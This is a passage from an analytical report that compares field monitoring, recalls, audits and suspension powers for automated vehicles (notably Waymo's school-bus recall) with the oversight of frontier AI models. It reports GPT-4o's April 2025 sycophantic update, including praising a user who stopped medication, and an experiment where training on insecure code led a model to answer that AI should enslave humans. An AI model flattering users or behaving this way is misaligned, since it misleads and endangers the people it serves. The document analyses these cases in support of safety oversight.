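An authority has to be able to check the account it receives. Jang's crash study showed that a company's narrative can leave out a recorded injury. The EU regulation lets authorities request the data behind a report and calls for the manufacturer to declare any processing it did first. Such a declaration would be especially useful for AI, because developers usually find incidents with classifiers, and changing the classifier can halve the count without any improvement in safety. Authorities could sensibly start by requesting access to tool logs, which would raise fewer privacy problems than access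 to conversations.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments on NHTSA RFC Re UNECE ADS GTR* (2026) likewise treats data and reporting as necessary for credible oversight of automated vehicles. The need may be greater for AI developers, because AI incidents can be harder for outsiders to see than car crashes.

### Burden, secrecy and misleading counts

Companies object that reporting takes staff away from safety work, especially in the days after an incident, when they are busiest and still know little about it. NHTSA's experience gives this objection some support, since the agency replaced its one-day deadline with a five-day one in 2025 and now proposes to streamline the reports further. A report written on the first day may be wrong just because it was rushed. Under the European code for AI developers, companies submit a short initial report and add detail later, which handles this problem reasonably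 well. The burden is a weak argument against reporting yearly totals, because a developer that monitors its models properly should already have most of the numbers.

Confidentiality is a harder problem for AI than for cars because incident reports could help people get past a model's safeguards. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. But so few developers are large enough to train these models that a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company it describes.

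Vehicle reporting shows that some companies will withhold crash details when the rules allow it. NHTSA publishes the crash data but lets companies withhold some fields as confidential business information, including the description of what happened. Tesla withheld those descriptions for its robotaxi crashes in 2025, so readers could see that a Tesla had crashed but not why. Waymo published its own. For AI incidents, authorities could restrict only the exact method, as in a register of triggers, and publish the consequences and the remedy. The vehicle rules have not settled the question of confidentiality either. The European Commission has proposed confidentiality rules for sharing reports under the UN texts, and the United Kingdom has criticised the existing provisions as too limited.

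Under-reporting is probably the most serious objection, because a company can meet every deadline and still report only the incidents it notices. Reports can also be late or incomplete. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delay to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. Cruise reported its 2023 crash promptly but did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Independent information exposed that omission, but an AI incident often leaves no witness, video or hospital record. Confidential reports from employees and users could partly make up for this lack of evidence, and California's law allows members of the public to report incidents directly to the state.

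The counts can also make companies that monitor more closely look less safe. When NHTSA first summarised its data on driver-assistance systems in June 2022, it listed 392 crashes, of which 273 involved Teslas and 90 involved Hondas. Tesla's cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while Honda relied largely on customer reports. Many news stories ranked the manufacturers even though NHTSA warned that the figures did not account for how many vehicles each company had on the road or how far they drove.

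Ranking developers by reported AI incidents would have the same fault. Anthropic looked for unintended actions by its models and published what it found, so its record may appear worse than that of a developer that has not looked. Authorities could reduce this problem by requiring each developer to publish how much activity it reviewed and what share of staged incidents its monitoring caught. If one developer reported 20 incidents and caught 90% of the staged ones, and another reported five and caught 10%, a reader could estimate about 22 real incidents for the first and 50 for the second. These estimates would be rough, because staged incidents may be easier to detect than real ones, but a developer would no longer look safer just because it found fewer incidents.

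## Turning field findings into redesign

A manufacturer can report every incident on time and still leave the fault in its product. The slow loop closes only when the manufacturer changes the product in response to a finding and later data confirm that the change worked.

### From a finding to a new release

Clause 13 of ISO's 2021 draft of ISO 21448 covers what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve an issue. Suppose fleet data show that dozens of cars with the same emergency braking system have braked hard at one empty bend. Engineers would first ask whether the braking could hurt someone and whether it happens more often than the manufacturer assumed at release.

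They would then replay the sensor data to look for the cause, and might find that a metal sign stands directly ahead of cars entering the bend and returns the same radar echo as a stopped van. Until it has a remedy, the manufacturer can make the car brake more gently when only the radar detects an obstacle. Ratiu and colleagues warn that such a restriction may not be enough to prevent losses.

Engineers modify the system under Clause 8, perhaps by retraining the perception software with examples of such signs, and update the specification to match. They then repeat the verification. They test the known hazardous scenario under Clause 10, in which the car should ignore the sign but still brake for a real van, and look for new failures that the change may have introduced under Clause 11.

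UL 4600 requires such improvements (clause 16.3.2) and also requires manufacturers to deal with the risks of the update that delivers them (clause 14.6.2). The safety case also needs correcting, because its claim about false braking turned out to be wrong. The manufacturer might add an SPI that counts hard braking at places where other traffic flows freely.

In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, the manufacturer then needs an audited system for managing software updates. The manufacturer has to know which software each vehicle runs, check that the update is compatible, and assess whether it affects safety or anything the authorities approved. If it affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before releasing the update. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or a safe state. The United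 States does not apply the regulation.

Regulated driving systems do not learn while they drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a UN document on AI in vehicles, retraining produces a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must verify and validate again before a controlled release. If each car adjusted its own network after every trip, a fleet of 10,000 would soon be running 10,000 slightly different, untested systems.

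Frontier models mostly follow the same pattern, since their weights stay fixed during use and the developer trains a new version centrally. But a rule that required new validation only after retraining would miss developers' changes to instructions, filters and the stored information about a user.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In American law, a recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect, together with a plan to remedy it. For automated vehicles the remedy is often a software update that the company has already installed.

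Waymo explained one such defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

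| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows for a school bus and drives on, the first case Waymo later links to the release |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent update |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the update on all affected cars |
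| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo's monitoring detected the first case, but a news report prompted the federal evaluation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing close to students getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

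By late November, cameras on Austin school buses had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. The school district complained that five came after Waymo said in a 5 November letter that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

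The district asked Waymo to stop driving when students travel. On 24 November, NHTSA asked the company whether it would do so, whether it had a software fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the suspension. It believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). NHTSA then gave it until 20 January to answer further questions, including whether the recall adequately fixed the problem (CBT News, *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*).

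Eight days before that deadline, a Waymo again passed a stopped school bus. The NTSB, which investigates accidents and issues recommendations, reconstructed the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo, which was empty, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

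By 23 January the Austin district had counted 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has replaced its preliminary evaluation with the recall query, which will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The NTSB's investigation remains open. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

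### Did the fix work?

NHTSA found that most incidents came after the fix, but the rate of violations could still have fallen a long way. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before 17 November, while the evaluation continued for almost a year afterwards. NHTSA has not published the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate the rates for the two periods. Still, an effective fix for such a simple traffic rule should have left very few incidents.

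By Waymo's own numbers, the fix seemed to have worked. Its report to NHTSA linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. At that pace, about five more would have followed between 17 November and the recall filing 23 days later. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of seeing none in that period would have been less than 1%, though some citations may not yet have reached the company.

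But Waymo counted only citations that it attributed to this cause. The January incident had a different cause. The car stopped correctly, but a person gave it the wrong answer, which better predictions could not have prevented. A parent at the bus stop would see the same hazardous behaviour in both cases. A manufacturer that judges a repair only by incidents with the cause it set out to remove can therefore report success while the danger continues.

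In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts that Waymo had found the main cause. He points out that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or slow down, which does not fit the explanation that a waiting car determines it is in the way. He thinks the repeated failures also cast doubt on Waymo's validation process, since the company had tested each fix before releasing it.

Koopman also compares Waymo with Austin's human drivers. About 200 Waymos had 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly one per 100 residents. The comparison is crude. By NHTSA's figures, a Waymo drove about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as much as a typical driver, which would reduce the ratio from twelve to about three. That would still be a poor result for a company that promises exceptional driving around school buses. About 98% of the human drivers cited in the autumn did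 not get a second citation. In principle, software should do even better because one correction can reach every car, but until the correction works, every car has the same fault.

### Restricting operation first

Koopman argues mainly that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain (ODD) until it had a proven fix. The cars could have avoided school routes at the relevant times, which districts publish, and shut down safely if they met a bus anyway. He says Waymo gambled with children's safety by continuing to drive. Waymo pointed to its low rate of pedestrian injuries, but this is a weak reply because a good average does not show that the cars handle school buses well.

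Waymo did restrict its cars in other cases. In April 2026, six of them drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's safety committee then limited freeway driving until engineers could find and address the root causes. The engineers found that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. The company began installing a fix on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June, 37 days after the restriction.

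The fix later failed on the road. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Waymo withdrew freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. As of 30 November it had no permanent remedy. Restricting operation protected people while engineers worked, but Waymo relied on the fix, which had passed its tests, when it decided to lift the restriction.

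An interim restriction can also last much longer than planned. One fault could let a Waymo car drive into standing water. Waymo told NHTSA that it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while it was still developing the final remedy.

### The cost of delay

A simple formula shows what each day without a repair costs:

*expected harms before repair* = *harm rate per use* × *uses per day* × *days to repair*

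Suppose people use a chatbot 2.5 billion times a day, and a new fault harms someone in one in 100 million uses. That is 25 people a day. If the repair takes five days, the expected number of harms is 125.

An interim measure can reduce the total before a full repair is ready. If new instructions to the model prevented 80% of the harm after the third day, the expected total would fall from 125 to 85, with 75 in the first three days and 10 in the last two.

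The formula can also favor waiting. In this example, skipping two days of tests would prevent 50 harms. But suppose the untested fix had a 10% chance of introducing a new fault that caused harm just as often and took 30 days to find and repair. The expected harm from that fault would be 0.1 × 25 × 30 = 75 harms, so the developer should run the tests. With a 5% chance, it would be about 38, so the developer should release the fix early. In practice nobody knows these probabilities well, and the harm rate is also unknown in the first days.

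For the school buses, 56 days passed between the first known case and the end of the rollout. Waymo took 38 days to identify the problem and decide on an update, six to validate it and begin the rollout, and 12 to install it everywhere. Faster diagnosis would have helped much more than faster installation.

### GPT-4o and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

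Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users to compare with the existing version. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It went with the test results and user feedback over the experts' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

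Users soon posted examples online, including one in which ChatGPT applauded someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

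OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Anthropic later found that users rated problematic conversations more highly than others, which supports this explanation.

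OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, add a trial phase that users could opt into, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April changes in advance because it expected few people to notice them.

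| Step | Vehicle process | Waymo and school buses | OpenAI and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Field monitoring under Clause 13 | Own monitoring, news video, cameras on buses | Users' posts and internal signals, within three days |
| Interim restriction | Limit speed, place or conditions | Declined to stop at school times | New system prompt on the fourth day |
| Root cause | Identify it before redesign | New predictions combined with an older feature; disputed | Several training changes combined; early assessment only |
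| Modification | Change the design | Urgent software update | Return to the previous version |
| Repeated verification | Known scenarios, then a search for new ones | Validated within six days; violations continued | Previous version already had a record of use |
| Safety case and indicators | Correct the claim, revise the SPIs | No revision described in the recall report | New sycophancy tests and grounds for blocking a launch |
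| Release | Controlled, under No. 156 where it applies | In stages over 12 days | Over about 24 hours |

OpenAI was much faster, mainly because it could restore a version that people had already used, which did not require understanding the fault. Rolling back works only for faults that an update introduced, and only if the developer notices them while the old version is still usable. It would not have helped with safeguards that weakened in long conversations, because OpenAI had no earlier version known to be free of that problem.

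OpenAI skipped one of the main steps in UL 4600, which is to attach a metric and threshold to a safety claim. Had it done so for a claim such as "this update does not make the model more sycophantic", someone would have had to check before release whether the testers' unease was justified. Restoring the old version left the model with whatever sycophancy it had before April. The redesign came in August 2025 with GPT-5, for which OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. According to its system card, the new main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, against 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

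### Causes that engineers cannot locate

In the road sign example, an engineer could replay the data and identify a radar echo as the cause. OpenAI could name the training changes it suspected, but to isolate the cause it would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change or combination of changes each time. Three changes give eight possible combinations, including none and all, and ten give 1,024.

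Looking inside a model gives only limited help in redesigning it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues used a standard method to locate where a language model stores particular facts, then tried to change those facts by editing different layers. Knowing a fact's location barely helped them predict which layer would be best to edit. Later work has been more encouraging. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that predicted when a model would behave maliciously across many topics, and they could strengthen or weaken the behaviour by adjusting that pattern.

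Carmakers now face the same difficulty. Older driving software has separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path, so engineers can check which part went wrong. In an end-to-end system, a single trained network does most or all of this, from camera images to steering. Koopman speculates that a move towards end-to-end learning is behind Waymo's trouble with school buses. He says he has long expected such systems to drive well in ordinary conditions but their rare errors to be hard to correct. Waymo says that a change to prediction disrupted a separate feature for priority vehicles, which suggests that its software still has distinct parts.

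Japan has been collecting the views of governments and industry on end-to-end driving for the UN vehicle forum. GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's latest status update, which covers root-cause analysis, unknown scenarios, training data and retraining. Participants broadly agreed that the framework of UN Regulation No. 185 can apply to end-to-end systems and that regulators should not treat them as a special case. They also recognised that it is important to explain what a system did, and Japan wants to explore this further as a basis for finding and correcting causes. It plans to discuss next whether to amend the regulation or revise the guidance.

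Treating end-to-end systems like any others prevents a manufacturer from escaping the duty to investigate by choosing a design that is hard to investigate. But engineers may be unable to give the explanation the rule would then require. A workable substitute, for cars and for AI models, might be to accept a cause as established when engineers can reliably produce the failure, remove it with a specific change and bring it back by reversing that change. This is slower than reading a fault code and requires the developer to keep old versions and training records, but nobody has to understand the whole network.

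### Repairs that change something else

Replacing a car's brake hose doesn't affect its headlights, but training a model to change one behaviour can change others, because it adjusts many of the same weights that produce them. A clear example is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

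That experiment trained a fault into a model, and repairs can spread in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to bring a misaligned model largely back to normal, even when the examples came from a different subject. A developer therefore has a good chance of removing a fault with a little training, but cannot assume that the training will leave other behaviour unchanged. After GPT-5 was released, many users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o, and within about a week OpenAI adjusted it to be warmer. OpenAI said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. It was right to check, because warmth and flattery are similar enough that correcting one could easily undo a repair to the other.

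Waymo's August release is the equivalent case for cars. Engineers who tested only whether the new predictions were accurate would have missed what the cars did beside a school bus. For both kinds of product, tests after a repair have to cover behaviour that nobody meant to change.

### Releases that come faster than full tests

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, about one every ten weeks, and it could change the system prompt within hours. Each change restarts the record of use. If a developer repeated every test and expert review before each change, the product would stay unrepaired in the meantime, and each day of delay would add the harm given by the formula.

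Developers can automate part of this more easily than carmakers can. Suppose a register contains 1,000 known triggers. Running each 150 times, enough for a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, would take 150,000 conversations. That is a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's daily traffic, and computers could finish it in hours. A carmaker can also replay scenarios in a simulator, but it has to show that the simulated rain and radar resemble the real ones. A chatbot receives text in testing just as it does in deployment, although simulated users may not behave like real ones.

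Testing old triggers would still have missed the sycophancy, because nobody had written a test for it. A staged release can catch some faults of this kind while few people are exposed to them. If 1% of the illustrative 2.5 billion daily uses went to the new version, the fault that harmed 25 people a day would harm one person every four days. But the smaller number of uses also makes rare faults harder to detect. By the rule of three, a full day at 1% would give a 95% chance of encountering a fault only if it occurred at least once in about eight million uses, and someone would still have to recognise it.

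OpenAI tested the April update on a few users before launch, which amounted to a small staged release, but it measured only whether they liked the answers. If OpenAI had instead measured how often the model endorsed a bad decision, it might have stopped the launch.

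## Independent checking and the power to halt operation

Waymo decided for itself that its school-bus repair was sufficient, and OpenAI decided for itself that users' approval of a new model outweighed its testers' doubts. An outsider might have disagreed in either case, but only with access to the company's evidence. If the company had then refused to act, only someone with legal power could have stopped it.

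### What a UL 4600 assessor checks

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor can work for the manufacturer. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide that one of the standard's principal contributors last updated in 2021, explains that the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. Experts on the development team do the substantive technical assessment.

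Suppose a manufacturer claims that snow is rare where its vehicles drive. The assessor can confirm that weather records support the claim, but it is mostly up to the manufacturer's own experts to judge whether the records cover enough winters.

The manufacturer doesn't have to show the safety case to anyone outside the company. The assessor reports how far the manufacturer has met the standard's requirements, but not what the safety case contains. A city deciding whether to welcome a robotaxi service could therefore learn that the safety case passed without being able to read it.

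### Audits and certificates in Europe

The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles gives outsiders more access. Before an authority can approve a vehicle type, the manufacturer must get a certificate for its safety management system by passing an audit and signing a declaration of compliance. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must also arrange periodic independent internal audits, and the regulation suggests one every two years.

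The authority examines the vehicle as well as the organisation. It spot-checks whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the vehicle's functions match it. It also tests the vehicle on a track and in real traffic, and simulates faults in individual components to see how the system reacts.

An authority can check at any time whether the manufacturer still deserves its certificate. It must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the manufacturer does not immediately address, though the regulation doesn't define "major" or set a number of days for "immediately". Losing the certificate doesn't automatically take vehicles off the road. It counts as a change to the vehicle's approval, which the authority may then withdraw if the manufacturer no longer meets the conditions. Member states separately keep the right to regulate how these vehicles operate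 in traffic.

The 2026 UN rules take a similar approach. The draft that Sidley summarised calls for periodic independent audits, both internal and external. UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official told AFP a few manufacturers were "already in the starting blocks".

### Britain's planned regulator

Britain has designed a more detailed system for vehicles already in use, but most of that system is not operating yet. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each automated vehicle will have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers to the government for how the vehicle drives.

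The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, describes how an in-use regulator would then monitor that company. Two existing agencies, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency, would probably do most of this monitoring on the transport minister's behalf.

The regulator could demand information, interview staff and, with a warrant, search premises. It would start with advice and warnings. If these failed, it could order specific corrections, impose a fine, change the conditions of a vehicle's authorisation, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company that gave false safety information would commit a crime, and its senior managers could go to prison if they had consented.

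The Act sets a low bar for suspension. The minister can suspend an authorisation if the company has failed to meet a requirement, or if the vehicle no longer drives safely and legally enough or has committed a single traffic infraction. The minister can also suspend it temporarily to investigate whether any of these has happened. A regulator with these powers could have acted after any new violation by a Waymo vehicle, without first settling whether the company's repair had worked. In practice, the government says it would also consider how serious an incident was, what caused it and whether it had happened before.

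The Act gives companies some protection. Under the ordinary procedure, the minister must first give notice with reasons and consider the company's reply. Under the Act's schedule on enforcement, the company can appeal to a tribunal, which must allow the appeal if the decision was unreasonable, rested on a mistaken finding of fact or involved a procedural error. The Act allows a suspension to be indefinite, but the minister can lift it at any time.

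The regulator would still depend heavily on manufacturers' figures. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the transport department, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) proposed that manufacturers collect the data and calculate the safety performance indicators. The regulator would gather comparable data on human drivers, compare the two and impose new requirements where necessary. The report also recommended using police and public reports to catch events that the vehicles miss.

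The government had not published its response to the call for evidence by 28 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* reported that the government planned a further consultation for the second half of the year. One part of the Act, on permits for driverless passenger services, has been in force since May, but the permits were still unused in early September. London's first robotaxi service, which Wayve runs with Uber, operates under ordinary private-hire licences that require a human driver, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026).

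Local authorities have less control. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) points out that the national government grants the permits and Transport for London can only give or withhold consent. The committee wants Transport for London to take over the licensing power. It is also unconvinced that safety results from American cities will apply to London's complex roads.

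### Approval before sale and self-certification

An EU authority can refuse to approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA has to find any problems after that. US federal standards must by law be specific and objective, which makes it hard for them to require a safety case. Sidley notes that no federal regulation yet specifically covers automated driving systems.

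Following UL 4600 is therefore largely voluntary. UL Standards & Engagement reports that Gatik, which runs automated delivery trucks, bases its safety case on the standard. A bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers of automated commercial trucks that cross state lines to make a safety case showing that the trucks are at least as safe as conventional ones. NHTSA may also cover safety management systems in its new voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

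The UN rules put little legal pressure on the United States to change this. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides it cannot adopt a global technical regulation need only notify the UN forum in writing and give the reason. American states can act faster through the permits they issue, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash.

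Prior approval protects people from failures that an authority can find in documents and tests. It gives much less protection from failures that appear only after millions of miles, so the EU still needs monitoring after sale. Self-certification lets companies accumulate those miles sooner, but it exposes other road users to the risk in the meantime.

### Whether the standards make vehicles safer

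No known study isolates the effect of UL 4600, ISO 21448 or an audited safety management system on crashes. Such a study would be difficult because few companies run driverless fleets, they operate in different places, and the most careful companies may be the most likely to adopt a standard. Waymo's record shows that a company can achieve a low injury rate in the United States, which does not require prior approval, but it does not show whether approval would have prevented the school-bus violations.

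Perren and colleagues suggest getting better evidence by checking data from vehicles in use for weaknesses in the approval scheme as well as in the vehicles. If approved vehicles kept failing in situations that the authority had assessed, the assessment would need changing.

Research on other industries suggests that outside checks can work. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for inspection with similar workplaces it had not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces. But the inspectors visited sites and could fine employers, so the result is stronger evidence for inspections backed by penalties than for document reviews.

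Critics fear that manufacturers will produce good paperwork instead of safe vehicles. The UN rules are open to this objection because they rely less on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. But fixed tests can also fail, as when Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only then. Independent researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The best way to address the critics' concern is therefore to use field data that the manufacturer does not control, such as the camera footage from Austin's school buses.

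Another objection is that assessors have a reason to please the companies that pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

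Vehicle regulators could copy that arrangement without changing any technical standard. The EU has already gone part of the way. After the Volkswagen scandal, it gave the Commission power to test vehicles itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

Critics also object that industry writes many of the standards it has to meet. UL Standards & Engagement replies that the nearly 40 voting members for UL 4600 include insurers, researchers, consumer advocates and government agencies as well as carmakers. That makes it harder for manufacturers to control the standard, but they still know the most about their own systems. A bigger problem is that when a standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, someone else has to decide it, and in the United States that is usually the manufacturer.

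### Who checks frontier models

Outsiders test many frontier models, mostly on terms that the developers set. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, says it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits. Refusing payment avoids the problem in Gujarat, but the developer still controls access. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication.

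Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models under voluntary agreements, but neither has the legal power to stop a release.

Laws require little independent checking. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how much they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits and the ability to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Meta has refused to sign, has stricter requirements. Signatories must have independent evaluators assess their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must also give some evaluators free access to these models after release.

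No authority has given a frontier developer anything like the European certificate for carmakers. The nearest equivalent is private certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI, which Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had. If Anthropic lost this certificate, it might lose some customers, but it would not have to withdraw a model.

### The European Commission's powers over models

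The EU AI Act gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over general-purpose models that resemble those of a vehicle authority. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can

- demand documents and information from the developer
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code
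- require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk
- require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The Act calls the last two "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There appears to be no public case of the Commission using these powers to restrict or withdraw a model.

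The Act lets the Commission request restriction or withdrawal "where necessary and appropriate", but specifies little about the evidence it would need. The Commission may first need time to request information and run an evaluation. It must then give the developer at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

Other kinds of authority have already stopped people from using chatbots. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing a data leak and the lack of age checks or a legal basis for collecting training data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and restored it on 28 April after making changes. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. These authorities relied on general laws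 and visible problems, and did not have to prove anything about the models' overall failure rates.

### Developers' promises to pause

Developers can halt a model faster than any authority can. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

Some of these promises now depend on competitors. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with a weaker commitment that depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The companies reasonably argue that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead, but a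 carmaker could not justify weakening its brakes because a competitor's were unsafe.

Anthropic nevertheless announced several pauses on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

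The pause on releases is closest to vehicle practice because Anthropic has tied it to a specific safeguard. It resembles Waymo's decision to stay off freeways until it had a fix for construction zones, and it has the same weakness, since the company decides when the fix is good enough. None of these decisions affects models that people already use.

### Who could suspend a deployed model

The table compares the main powers to halt vehicles and models.

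| Authority | Grounds | Speed | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU approval authorities, vehicles | Major failings in safety management that the manufacturer does not address | "Immediately", with no number of days | In force, but losing the certificate does not itself stop vehicles |
| British transport minister, vehicles | Unmet requirement, traffic infraction or failure to drive safely and legally | Notice and a chance to reply in ordinary cases | Main scheme not yet operating |
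| California DMV, vehicles | Unsafe operation or misrepresented safety information | 22 days after the Cruise crash | In force and used |
| European Commission, models | "Necessary and appropriate" | Usually at least ten working days for a reply | In force; no known use |
| Italian data protection authority, models | Breach of data protection law | Immediate in 2023 | In force and used |
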